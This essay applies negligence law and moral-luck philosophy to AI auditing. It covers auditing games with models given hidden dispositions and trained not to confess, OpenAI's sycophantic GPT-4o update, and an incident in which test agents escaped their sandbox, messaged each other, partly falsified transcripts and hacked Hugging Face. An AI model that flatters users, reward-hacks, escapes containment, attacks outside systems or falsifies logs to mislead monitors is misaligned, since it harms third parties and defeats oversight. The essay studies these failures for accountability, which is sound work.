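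The scoring was generous because it gave the auditor ten chances to be right, while engineers at a company would have to investigate each guess to learn which one was true. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all of which had the weaker training against confession. This may have somewhat raised the results on the easier models.

### When the evidence is there but the auditor misses it

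Sheshadri and colleagues call it a "tool-to-agent gap" when a tool produces good evidence but does not help the auditor find the answer. To look for such cases, they also tested the tools without an auditor. They told a language model what the planted disposition was and asked whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence for it. This test comes close to measuring an informed detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues note that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than coming up with the right hypothesis. Someone investigating after a harm only has to recognise the evidence.

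One of the models cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right answers only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder displayed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This looks like a strong clue to anyone who knows about the cheating. The auditor saw it, asked the model some general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the disposition.

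Another model became steadily more excitable during a conversation. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy. The medication company's engineers could have made the opposite mistake, taking their assistant's agreement with patients for friendliness.

Auditors also neglected tools that would have helped them. In two thirds of the attempts that offered text completion, the auditor never used it. A company can likewise have a tool and rarely use it, though a critic may picture its engineers using it well and often.

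Other tools took up auditors' time. Auditors who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those who could only chat with it. Half of the auditors with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and auditors then investigated the false confessions.

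Anthropic offers a rough comparison between informed and blind searches. A second AI agent received a description of a behaviour and had to build a test for it. In 88% of attempts, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The investigating agent, which had no such description, won the Marks game 13% of the time. The tasks used different models and dispositions, so the difference does not measure the effect of knowledge alone, but it suggests that this effect could be much larger than the factor of about 1.8 in Harvey's mammogram study.

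### What an explanation is worth to a decision

Any account of the tool-to-agent gap needs a way to compare the information in a tool's output with the use that people make of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, do this by valuing an explanation according to how much it improves a particular decision. They begin with someone who must choose an action a without knowing the true state of the world s. The utility u(a, s) measures how good each action is in each state. A perfectly rational person who sees a signal v, such as a tool's result, would choose the action with the highest expected utility given v. Averaged over all the results the tool might give, her expected utility is

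R(V) = E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | v] ]

Without the signal, she would choose the one action that is best on average, with expected utility R(0). The value of the information is R(V) − R(0).

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the medication company's engineers can only release the assistant or hold it back. Releasing a sound assistant earns $10m, releasing one with the dangerous disposition loses $100m, and holding it back earns nothing. If the chance that it has the disposition is 5%, releasing it earns $4.5m on average, so without the tool they release it.

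At the tool's blind detection rate of 40% and false alarm rate of 20%, they should hold back any assistant it flags. On average this avoids $2m of losses and gives up $1.9m of earnings, so the tool is worth $0.1m. At the investigator's informed detection rate of 90%, it would be worth $2.6m. An assessor who used that rate would therefore overvalue the tool by a factor of 26, even though the rate is only 2.25 times the blind rate.

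A signal that never changes the best action, like the X-ray in Baron and Hershey's experiment, is worth nothing by this measure.

All this assumes that the engineers use the result perfectly. Guo and colleagues measure actual use separately by comparing the decisions of people who receive the explanation with the decisions of people who do not. They call the difference the explanation's behavioural value. If the engineers acted on only half of the alarms, the tool in the example would have a behavioural value of $0.05m.

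They also tested the method in a small audit. They trained one text model on online comments that included toxic ones, and another on comments without them. A judge then had to decide whether a given model had seen toxic comments, with the help of that model's most important sparse autoencoder features. For a perfectly rational judge, three features carried about 96% of the value of all the available information. But the actual judge was a language model standing in for a human, and its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 points with five.

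The features contained nearly all the necessary information, but the judge used almost none of it. The judge even had the topic of the question, toxic comments, which an auditor in a blind game would not have had. Human experts might have done better, so the gap may not be the same size for them.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with an AI system's help. Highlighting the words that most influenced the system's output raised people's accuracy by 10 points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the difference could be due to chance. Explanations may therefore help partly by making people read more carefully. If so, better performance by engineers using an interpretability tool would not show that the tool had given them any accurate information about the model.

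### Why a tool has no single detection rate

The medication example used one blind detection rate for the auditing tool, but a real tool's rate depends heavily on the disposition. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows this with biases in medical models. (Researchers call a model with a planted disposition a "model organism".) The researchers trained models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or to give Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor then investigated the 163 models that had clearly learned their bias. A language model scored the auditor's conclusions from 1 to 5 by how well they matched the true bias.

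The researchers had trained the models only to pick an answer, not to explain it. When the models were asked to reason step by step, their written reasoning openly relied on the patient's race in 79% of the answers that showed the race bias, on gender in 44% of those that showed the gender bias, and on age in only 9% of those that showed the age bias. The auditor did best on race and worst on age.

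Across the models, the correlation between how often a model verbalised its bias and how well the auditor did without interpretability tools was 0.79. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. There were only three biases, so some of the correlation may come from other differences between them that made race easier to find than age. It is still plausible that verbalising the bias helped the auditor, who had only the model's words to go on without those tools.

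The auditor also asked the most questions of the models on which it did worst, those with the age bias. It questioned them about four times on average, and the models with the race bias about three times, out of a budget of 15 turns. More questions might have helped, since it left most of its budget unused. An assessor who learns that the engineers spent little time on a problem should bear in mind that they could not tell beforehand which problems needed more.

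The usefulness of the other tools also depended on the bias. All three interpretability tools that Wang and colleagues tested helped with race, but steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's score on age. In one case, the auditor saw a question about a patient who had started taking valproic acid. The steered model wrongly brought up lithium, a different drug. The auditor theorized that the model linked bipolar disorder with lithium, and in one attempt used its entire budget on that theory. It did not test for age in any of its attempts on this model, and its average score fell from 3.11 to 1.

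AuditBench shows the same dependence, and its numbers fit the medication case better because one of its planted dispositions is deferring to users who are wrong. With chat alone, the auditor found this disposition in 17 of 64 attempts (27%). With Petri's summaries, it succeeded in 41 (64%). For another disposition, excessive concern for animal welfare, chat alone did better, with 60 successes compared with 37 for Petri. Over all the dispositions, Petri did slightly worse than chat alone.

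The critic of the medication company could truthfully say that a tool like Petri finds this type of fault 64% of the time. Using that rate would raise the calculated chance of prevention from 16% to about 26%. But the engineers did not know which type of fault they had, and on average the tool would not have improved their chances. To judge breach, an assessor should therefore use the tool's average rate over the dispositions a careful engineer would have worried about. To judge causation, she should use the blind rate for the disposition the model actually had.

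The success rate also depends on how the model acquired its disposition. Text completion with the second model's help succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned from documents, but the average works out to about 31% on those that had learned from conversations. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points. A developer looking for an unintended disposition would not know in advance which group it resembles.

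### How often the tools raise false alarms

Without a false alarm rate, an assessor can't work out what the engineers could have concluded from an alarm, or how much work investigating the alarms would have taken. Researchers report this rate much less often than the detection rate.

AuditBench cannot measure a false alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted disposition. An auditor told to guess would presumably also make guesses about a sound model. Wrong guesses about the 56 models cannot be counted as false alarms, because the researchers did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, and some of these guesses may describe real faults that nobody planted.

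Wang and colleagues let their auditor call a model biased, clean or inconclusive, but all 163 models in their main results were biased. Anthropic included models without the planted behaviour when it tested the agent that builds tests, but the 88% it reported combines missed behaviours and false alarms, so the two cannot be separated.

The nearest figure for a blind search comes from *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which studies methods for getting models to describe their own dispositions. The new method named a distinctive but wrong behaviour in 29% of its responses, compared with 59% for an existing method. The paper points out that a confident wrong answer can mislead an auditor, whereas no answer is merely unhelpful. Both figures come from models that had something to find, so they don't measure how often the methods would report a fault in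 a sound model.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that looks for patterns of answers that are unlikely given a test-taker's overall score. The researchers set the false alarm rate in advance by choosing a threshold that flags 10% of 171 ordinary models. They then had models alter their answers to a safety test in various ways. The method flagged between 80% and 100% of the runs with targeted changes. When the changes were uniform, it flagged 2 of 11 runs in one version of the experiment, 2 of 10 in another and 7 of 10 in a third.

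Even with the false alarm rate fixed, the same tool could be excellent or nearly useless. If 5% of models had altered their answers, an alarm would raise the probability that a given model had done so to about 32% at a detection rate of 91%, but only to about 9% at a detection rate of 18%. Engineers who saw the alarm would not know which detection rate applied, because the rate depends on the kind of change they were trying to detect.

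Anthropic has also designed a game that includes benign models. It trained three models to sabotage work when its own staff used them, for example by deleting data, and added two benign ones. A human auditor, working with an AI auditor, had to identify the saboteurs among the five. This is closer to the decision a developer makes before a release than a game in which every model has a planted disposition. But two benign models are too few to measure false alarms, because an auditor who cleared both could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 80%.

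### From planted dispositions to unintended ones

Nobody planted the medication assistant's habit, so the rates from auditing games may be too high or too low for it.

The success rates in these tests may be too high because planting a disposition tends to leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small part of a model's activations in ways that people can often read. An unintended disposition may be spread more widely. The documents used to plant a disposition also describe it in words, which text completion can elicit. The ratings that shaped the medication assistant contained no description of its habit.

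Planting a disposition can also damage a model more broadly. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules for recommending cars. On unrelated mathematics problems, a language model could distinguish these models' written reasoning from the original model's about 77% of the time (chance is 50%). When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by a gentler method, the figure fell to 53–58%.

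The more natural models were not always harder to audit, so the results, which are only correlations, don't support treating the published rates as upper limits. In a set of 19 models with harmless quirks, one interpretability tool worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities. Among the medical models, those with the race bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but those with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their chat ability.

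The published rates may also be too low. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, which nobody did to the medication assistant. Had an engineer asked the assistant whether it had any bad habits, it might have said that it agreed with people too much. (It might also have said something plausible and untrue.)

Some models barely show the dispositions planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 7 of 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller language model, passed a check for their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. An auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been partly right, and counting those attempts as failures makes the tools look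 worse than they are. The paper's own method worked on all seven models that passed, but it might not have worked on all 13.

An auditor in a game usually knows there is something to find, unlike an engineer checking a model before release. That knowledge may help a little, as it seemed to in the pilot study of radiologists that Houssami and Hunter describe. Wang and colleagues told their auditor that the model might or might not be biased. But they also said it was a medical model, and first showed the auditor ten answers, three of them to questions that could trigger the bias. The medication company's engineers also knew the subject, but nobody had picked out three suspicious answers for them to read.

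Test conversations can also differ from real ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well Petri audits could pass for real use. The audits had an average "realism win rate" of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor was given instructions, tools and code from actual deployments. The more realistic audits did not find significantly more or less reward hacking, so in this case the artificial setting seems not to have distorted the result much. It could have a larger effect on a habit that depends on small details of how patients talk.

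Auditors are also changing. The AuditBench results came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model at the time, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may need less help with their tools. A company releasing a model today could have a better auditor than those results suggest. An assessor should use the success rate of auditors available at the time of release, because a success with next year's auditor would show little about what the engineers could have found.

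### What Anthropic ran before releasing a model

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran an alignment audit that looked for sycophancy and hidden goals, among other things. For the audit, it built an AI agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. The agent found several behaviours that Anthropic then described in the system card, the report that accompanies a release. One was a "spiritual bliss" state that the model's conversations tended to drift into. The investigating agent from the Marks game also found notable behaviours, and Anthropic used tests written by the third agent in its later work.

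This matters for breach because, under Choi's account, a developer cannot plead ignorance of a technique in common use. One leading company's practice does not establish a custom, but it makes it harder for a similar company to say that AI auditors were only a research idea. The argument is weaker for individual interpretability tools, because some added little in AuditBench, and for small companies, which may not be able to afford so much auditing.

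Anthropic points out that a list of an audit's findings doesn't show how much the audit missed. To get a rough idea, it tested the conversation-holding agent on ten planted behaviours, and the agent found seven. With so few behaviours, the agent's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, even for behaviours of the same kind.

The agent also reached seven out of ten by producing many conversations that might be worrying, and a person then had to read them to decide which ones were. If a similar agent had examined the medication assistant, one of its transcripts might well have shown the dangerous advice, but an engineer would have had to pick it out from all the others.

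## Incidents in which developers said what would have caught the problem

After a real incident, there is no planted answer to score the developer against, so the best evidence is often the developer's own account of what its staff saw beforehand and which check would have helped. OpenAI has published such accounts of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and of a test in which AI agents broke into another company's systems.

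### The update that "felt" slightly off

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff saw that it was misbehaving, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

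OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well on prepared tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests required before deployment measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also chatted with the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

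OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Looking back, it wrote that the testers had been hinting at something important. They may have been, but Fischhoff's students also found a sentence about British officers more relevant once they believed the British had won.

To judge the decision, an assessor would need to know how often testers also felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. As an invented example, suppose 1 update in 10 has a serious fault and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 30% of the sound ones, their unease raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 23%. If they feel uneasy about only 5% of the sound ones, it raises the probability to 64%. A 23% chance of a fault might justify a few more days of testing, while a 64% chance would probably justify holding the update back.

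OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, but does not say how testers felt about the others. Even if testers had been comfortable with four earlier updates and all four had turned out well, their true rate of unease about sound updates could still have been around 50%, because four updates are too few to estimate it precisely.

The testers' original notes would also help, because people might later remember only that testers found the model "off". One tester might have disliked its exclamation marks while another noticed that it agreed with everything, and only the second would have told the company what to test.

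OpenAI's own reason for running vibe checks makes the launch harder to defend. The company describes them as a way to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss, so they were meant for cases like this one, where the testers disagreed with the test and trial results. The user trial was also weak evidence against the testers, because it measured whether people liked the update, and the new reward had trained the model to be liked. Staff could have noticed this before the launch.

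The missing sycophancy test is a separate complaint, similar to the one about the medication company's unused auditing tool. But the medication company's engineers had no particular reason to look for agreement about quitting medicines. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore didn't need hindsight to single out sycophancy from the many possible faults. Unless the test would have been unusually expensive, leaving it out looks unreasonable.

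The test would probably have detected the change, which became obvious within two days of release, but it is less clear that it would have stopped the launch. In the formula for the chance of prevention, D may have been high while A remained doubtful. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for misbehaviour such as deception more to track progress than to block launches. Managers would have had to weigh a bad sycophancy score against good results elsewhere and satisfied users. They had already discounted the testers' unease when weighing it against the same evidence, though a score might have persuaded them. OpenAI has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

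Several lawsuits allege much clearer warnings. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes a press release claiming that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite "internal warnings" that it was dangerously sycophantic. These suits appear to concern the model's original release in 2024, so the testers' remarks about the 2025 update don't support them. If the plaintiffs can produce a written warning that named sycophancy, it would be far stronger evidence than a feeling that something was off.

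An amended complaint for Jacob Irwin, a user, alleges that his harm was the "predictable result" of deliberate design choices rather than an unforeseen edge case (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025). A court will have to ask who could have predicted the harm, and from what information. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) quotes his claim that the company ignored internal and external safety warnings. But his complaint rests on "information and belief" for everything except OpenAI's public statements, which means the state believes those allegations but does not claim to know them first-hand.

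Other plaintiffs say OpenAI had warnings about particular users. One lawsuit alleges that the company knew a woman's stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. If these allegations are true, the company already had the information and failed to act on it, so it did not need a better detection tool.

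### The monitor that did not run

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which could use tools and take many steps without a person directing them. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment, but some found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

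In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, which was not in use at the time, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The system checks a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's claim can be tested against each factor in the chance of prevention.

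It seems OpenAI could have monitored these agents (R). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. It had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests because they would have hidden what the models could do, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that blocks nothing. Monitoring takes computing power, but a developer can hardly call a technique too experimental when it already uses it elsewhere.

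KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This admission is strong evidence of breach if the researchers held that view before July, but much weaker evidence if they formed it while investigating the attack.

The detection rate (D) is harder to judge, because the claim is about the system OpenAI was using in late August. By then the company had revised and substantially expanded its monitoring. It had also used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitor in its retrospective review better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI does not say whether the deployed system includes these improvements. If they are included, the claim partly reflects an informed detection rate. An assessor needs the detection rate of the monitor that OpenAI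 could have run in early July.

That rate may still have been high, because the agents often described their misconduct openly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents that came across the unauthorised message board often expressed great excitement, and one exclaimed in its reasoning that it had found other agents. An agent taking part in the attack reasoned that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". Most of the dispositions planted in AuditBench were better hidden.

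Wijk and his colleagues, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsified parts could have misled a monitor, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

OpenAI says two other tools would have flagged the problem. One is auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript OpenAI tested. This is better evidence than the claim about the revised monitor, because OpenAI had already built auto-review for its customers. The other is the set of filters that stop customers from using OpenAI's models for dangerous hacking. These filters would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe, but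 that means very little because the test required agents to write working attacks. The filters should also have flagged agents that obeyed the rules.

Both the monitor and auto-review would apparently have detected the agents, so an engineer choosing between them beforehand would have had a good chance of catching the problem with either. Picking the tool after the harm therefore distorts the judgment less here. But OpenAI ran both experiments itself, on transcripts it already knew to be bad.

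### One transcript and millions of others

OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for the monitor on ordinary work when it makes this claim. It clearly expects some, because under its new rules it asks staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A defender of the company could argue that recognising misconduct in a transcript from the attack is much easier than raising a useful alert when that transcript is one of millions. OpenAI's retrospective review did cover millions of transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million it read.

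This argument is strong when misconduct is rare, as it was with the medication assistant. In July, misconduct did not stay rare. Wijk and colleagues report that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Suppose there were 20,000 agents and a monitor would have caught half of those on the board and wrongly flagged 1% of the other agents. Once 1,200 had joined, it would have raised about 600 genuine alarms and 188 false ones, which would have been hard to overlook.

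But responders would have needed an earlier alarm to get at least a day's warning before the breach. A little over 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. With 50 agents, the same monitor would have raised about 25 genuine alarms and 200 false ones. Responders might still have noticed that the 25 genuine alarms all mentioned a message board, but that depends on whether the false alarms looked similar, which is why the missing rate is so important.

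Some alarms would also have been correct but trivial. OpenAI says that most cheating by its models consists of things like finding answers on public websites, and that it can be hard to distinguish a clever shortcut from cheating. A monitor for cheating would have flagged many runs in which this behaviour harmed nobody.

Hindsight also affects which measurements look informative. After the incident, OpenAI went back to a training run that had helped produce the main model responsible and counted the unauthorised messages between agents. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. Staff tracking only the overall rate would have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI may have thought to separate out the serious cases only because it knew what the agents went on to do.

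### The warnings that staff received

OpenAI claims only that the monitor would have paged its security team. To prevent the attack, someone would also have had to act on the page (A) and choose a remedy that worked (M). OpenAI's staff received other warnings that summer, which provide some evidence of how they might have responded. The table uses the company's own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
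|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to the hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of a shared service | Staff took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
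| 19 July, after the breach | A security tool reported unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June gives particular reason to doubt that paging staff in July would have prevented the attack. The tool worked, and the people who investigated found agents communicating when they should have been isolated, but they let the test continue. A monitor that quoted an agent's reasoning might have alarmed them more than a report of network scanning. But three or four warnings are too few to estimate how often staff would have acted.

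After the outage on 5 July, staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about instead of stopping the test, and by 8 July the agents had reached the internet again by another route. Stopping the test would almost certainly have prevented the attack. The response on 19 July suggests that a day's notice would have been enough if staff had taken the alert seriously.

Whether a monitor prevents an incident depends heavily on how staff respond to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the monitor had a 90% chance of detecting the agents, that responders had a 50% chance of acting, and that, if they acted, they had a 50% chance of stopping the test instead of making another repair that failed. The chance of prevention would be about 23%. If responders followed the rule that OpenAI introduced afterwards, they might act 90% of the time and choose a remedy that worked 95% of the time, which would raise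 the chance to about 77% with the same monitor. An assessor who imagines the new monitor paging a team that follows the new rule is therefore changing both the monitor and the response.

Even the new arrangements may leave a gap between detection and action. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected another agent's escape within minutes on 20 September, but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. A two-hour delay would have been harmless in July if the alert had come a day early, but another attack might move faster.

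Critics can make a strong case from these warnings without mentioning the monitor. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, emphasise that an internal team noticed the internet access in late May. According to The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the company "disregarded red flags". Hindsight weakens this charge less than a charge about an unused tool, because critics can cite records of what staff saw and when, and don't have to imagine what a tool would have shown.

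Hindsight can still make those warnings look clearer than they were. A hacking test will set off alarms about hacking, and the responders may have seen many such alarms turn out to be harmless. The leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July also didn't know what others had seen in May and June. That may excuse them personally, but it excuses the company much less, because the company decided how its teams shared information.

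The Hand formula gives a reason to think that letting the test continue on 27 June was careless. Stopping it would have delayed some measurements, but the burden was probably modest, since the company managed a short interruption after the outage a week later. The responders knew that agents chosen for a hacking test, running without the usual safeguards, had escaped one of the limits on their behaviour. The possible harm from that was large, whether or not they could foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular. This argument relies only on what they knew that day, although it would be weaker if similar discoveries had been common and harmless.

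OpenAI seems not to have decided how much to concede. It wrote in its technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should" have. "Could" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should" comes close to admitting that the company fell short of reasonable care.

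### What California alleges

Several governments began asking questions before anyone sued over the attack. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, as Clough (2026) reports in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. California opened an investigation that month and sued on 16 November.

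The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking its unfair competition law. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations by late November. Because the state is not suing for ordinary negligence, the court may never have to decide whether the monitor would have prevented the attack.

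California's phrase "entirely foreseeable" could mean several things. According to Fortune (2026), AI safety researchers had warned for years that incidents like this were coming. Their warnings made it foreseeable that hacking agents might one day escape a test, and gave OpenAI a reason to watch its agents closely. But nobody could have learned from those warnings on 7 July that the rebuilt service had another weakness, which OpenAI says was previously unknown. California's argument is stronger if it means that a company that has just found one serious weakness should expect others.

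The state also says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the lawsuit was filed. If dozens of these incidents came before July, the company had ample reason to monitor its tests, but they are weak evidence of what staff should have expected if most came later or were discovered only because monitoring improved.

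The figure of 80 counts incidents, not successful attacks. If most of the incidents ended harmlessly, a responder in June had some reason to expect that this one would too. But the same record would make the company harder to excuse, because even a small risk adds up over dozens of incidents.

### Who tells the story

OpenAI published its accounts of GPT-4o and Hugging Face after things had gone wrong in public. It has published no comparable account of a launch that testers disliked but users enjoyed without harm, or of a June alert that staff ignored without harm. Companies may not have to report even the harmful cases. California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Reports selected in this way can show that a warning came before a harm, but not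 how often similar warnings were followed by no harm.

OpenAI also has an interest in how people understand these events, but an assessor can't assume that everything in these accounts favours the company. Saying that its current monitor would have caught the agents reassures people that OpenAI has fixed the problem, but may also lead them to ask why no monitor was running in July. Similarly, the admission about GPT-4o makes the company look candid and gives plaintiffs something to quote.

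The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues does not settle the claim about the monitor. Its remit did not include confirming OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They stand by their conclusions, but say that some of their judgments took into account the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators.

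California is not neutral either, because it wants to show that the attack was predictable. Its complaint draws partly on OpenAI's disclosures, so where the two accounts agree, the state may be repeating the company. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Testing the claim about the monitor would require the version that existed in early July and a record of its alerts on runs where nothing went wrong.

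## Whether blame requires that the tool would have worked

It may never be clear whether OpenAI's monitor would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Whether that doubt should reduce the blame depends on whether people deserve blame only for their choices or also for the results, which moral philosophers have long disputed. Negligence law considers both the choice, under breach, and its result, under causation.

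### Three companies that skip the same tool

Three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, release similar medication assistants after the same ordinary tests. All three considered the auditing tool and decided not to use it, for the same reasons. Alder's assistant harms nobody. Birch's assistant has a fault that puts several users in hospital, and the tool would have led the engineers to repair it in time. Cedar's assistant does the same harm, but the tool would have missed the fault.

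According to the control principle, people are morally responsible only for what they can control. The engineers controlled whether to run the tool but not the outcome, so on this view the three companies deserve equal blame. Others accept resultant moral luck, the idea that someone can deserve more blame because an action happened to end badly. On that view, Birch may deserve more blame than Alder.

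Thomas Nagel's essay "Moral Luck" describes a case similar to failing to use a detection tool. A lorry driver who has not had his brakes checked recently runs over a child. If this lapse contributed to the death, he will blame himself for the death, though he would have had only a small lapse to regret if no child had run into the road. Nagel thought that the harsher judgment conflicts with the control principle, but that people could not easily give up either. He did not conclude that the harsher judgment is correct.

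Bernard Williams described a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that a bystander would not, and people would think less of him if he didn't. This regret is not an admission of guilt. An engineer whose company took every reasonable precaution might feel the same regret about the patients in hospital, and an assessor should not treat her apology as evidence of carelessness.

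Nagel's driver blames himself for the death only if his lapse contributed to it. If a mechanic would have passed the brakes, skipping the check made no difference. So a believer in moral luck can blame Birch more than Alder for leaving out the tool, but has little reason to blame Cedar more than Alder for it. (She might still blame Cedar for releasing the assistant at all, but that is a different complaint.)

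Usually nobody can tell whether a company is like Birch or like Cedar. With a 16% chance of prevention, about 8 in every 50 companies whose assistants cause this harm are like Birch and the other 42 are like Cedar. So even someone who thinks consequences add to blame should hesitate to say that a particular company is to blame for the hospital admissions because it skipped the tool.

### Harm as evidence of a bad attitude

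Levy (2015), in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, argues that actual harm should not add to blame. He thinks blame should match the quality of a person's will, roughly how much regard they showed for morality and for other people. Nobody can observe that regard directly, and people who do harm on purpose have a reason to pass it off as an accident, so Levy suggests that humans evolved to treat harm as a sign of a bad attitude.

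This would explain why cases of moral luck feel puzzling. People believe that blame should match attitude, and they tend to assume that a worse harm comes from a worse attitude. Then a philosopher tells them that two drivers had the same attitude but only one hit a child. They can't hold all three beliefs at once, and Levy expects the urge to blame the unlucky driver to persist even after they accept that the attitudes were the same. He thinks they should ignore that urge whenever they have better evidence about the person's state of mind. For the medication company, that evidence might include messages in which the engineers discussed whether to run the tool.

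Levy admits that his evolutionary explanation is speculative, and he considers hindsight bias as a rival. A harm seems to have been more likely once it has happened, so the person who caused it seems less unlucky, or seems to have had a worse attitude if they overlooked the risk. Levy doubts that this is the whole explanation but leaves open whether his own account is a special case of it. To correct her judgment, an assessor would need evidence of the engineers' attitude if Levy's account is right, and a sound estimate of the original risk if hindsight bias is the cause.

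Levy wants blame to follow the likely consequences of an action, so a driver who took a terrible risk deserves heavy blame whether lucky or unlucky. This standard is awkward to apply to the hospital admissions, which were never likely at a 5% risk. But a company that dismissed a 5% chance of putting patients in hospital would still have shown little regard for them. Levy also says that the size of a risk someone knowingly runs bears on blame, which seems the better way to apply his view to rare but serious harms.

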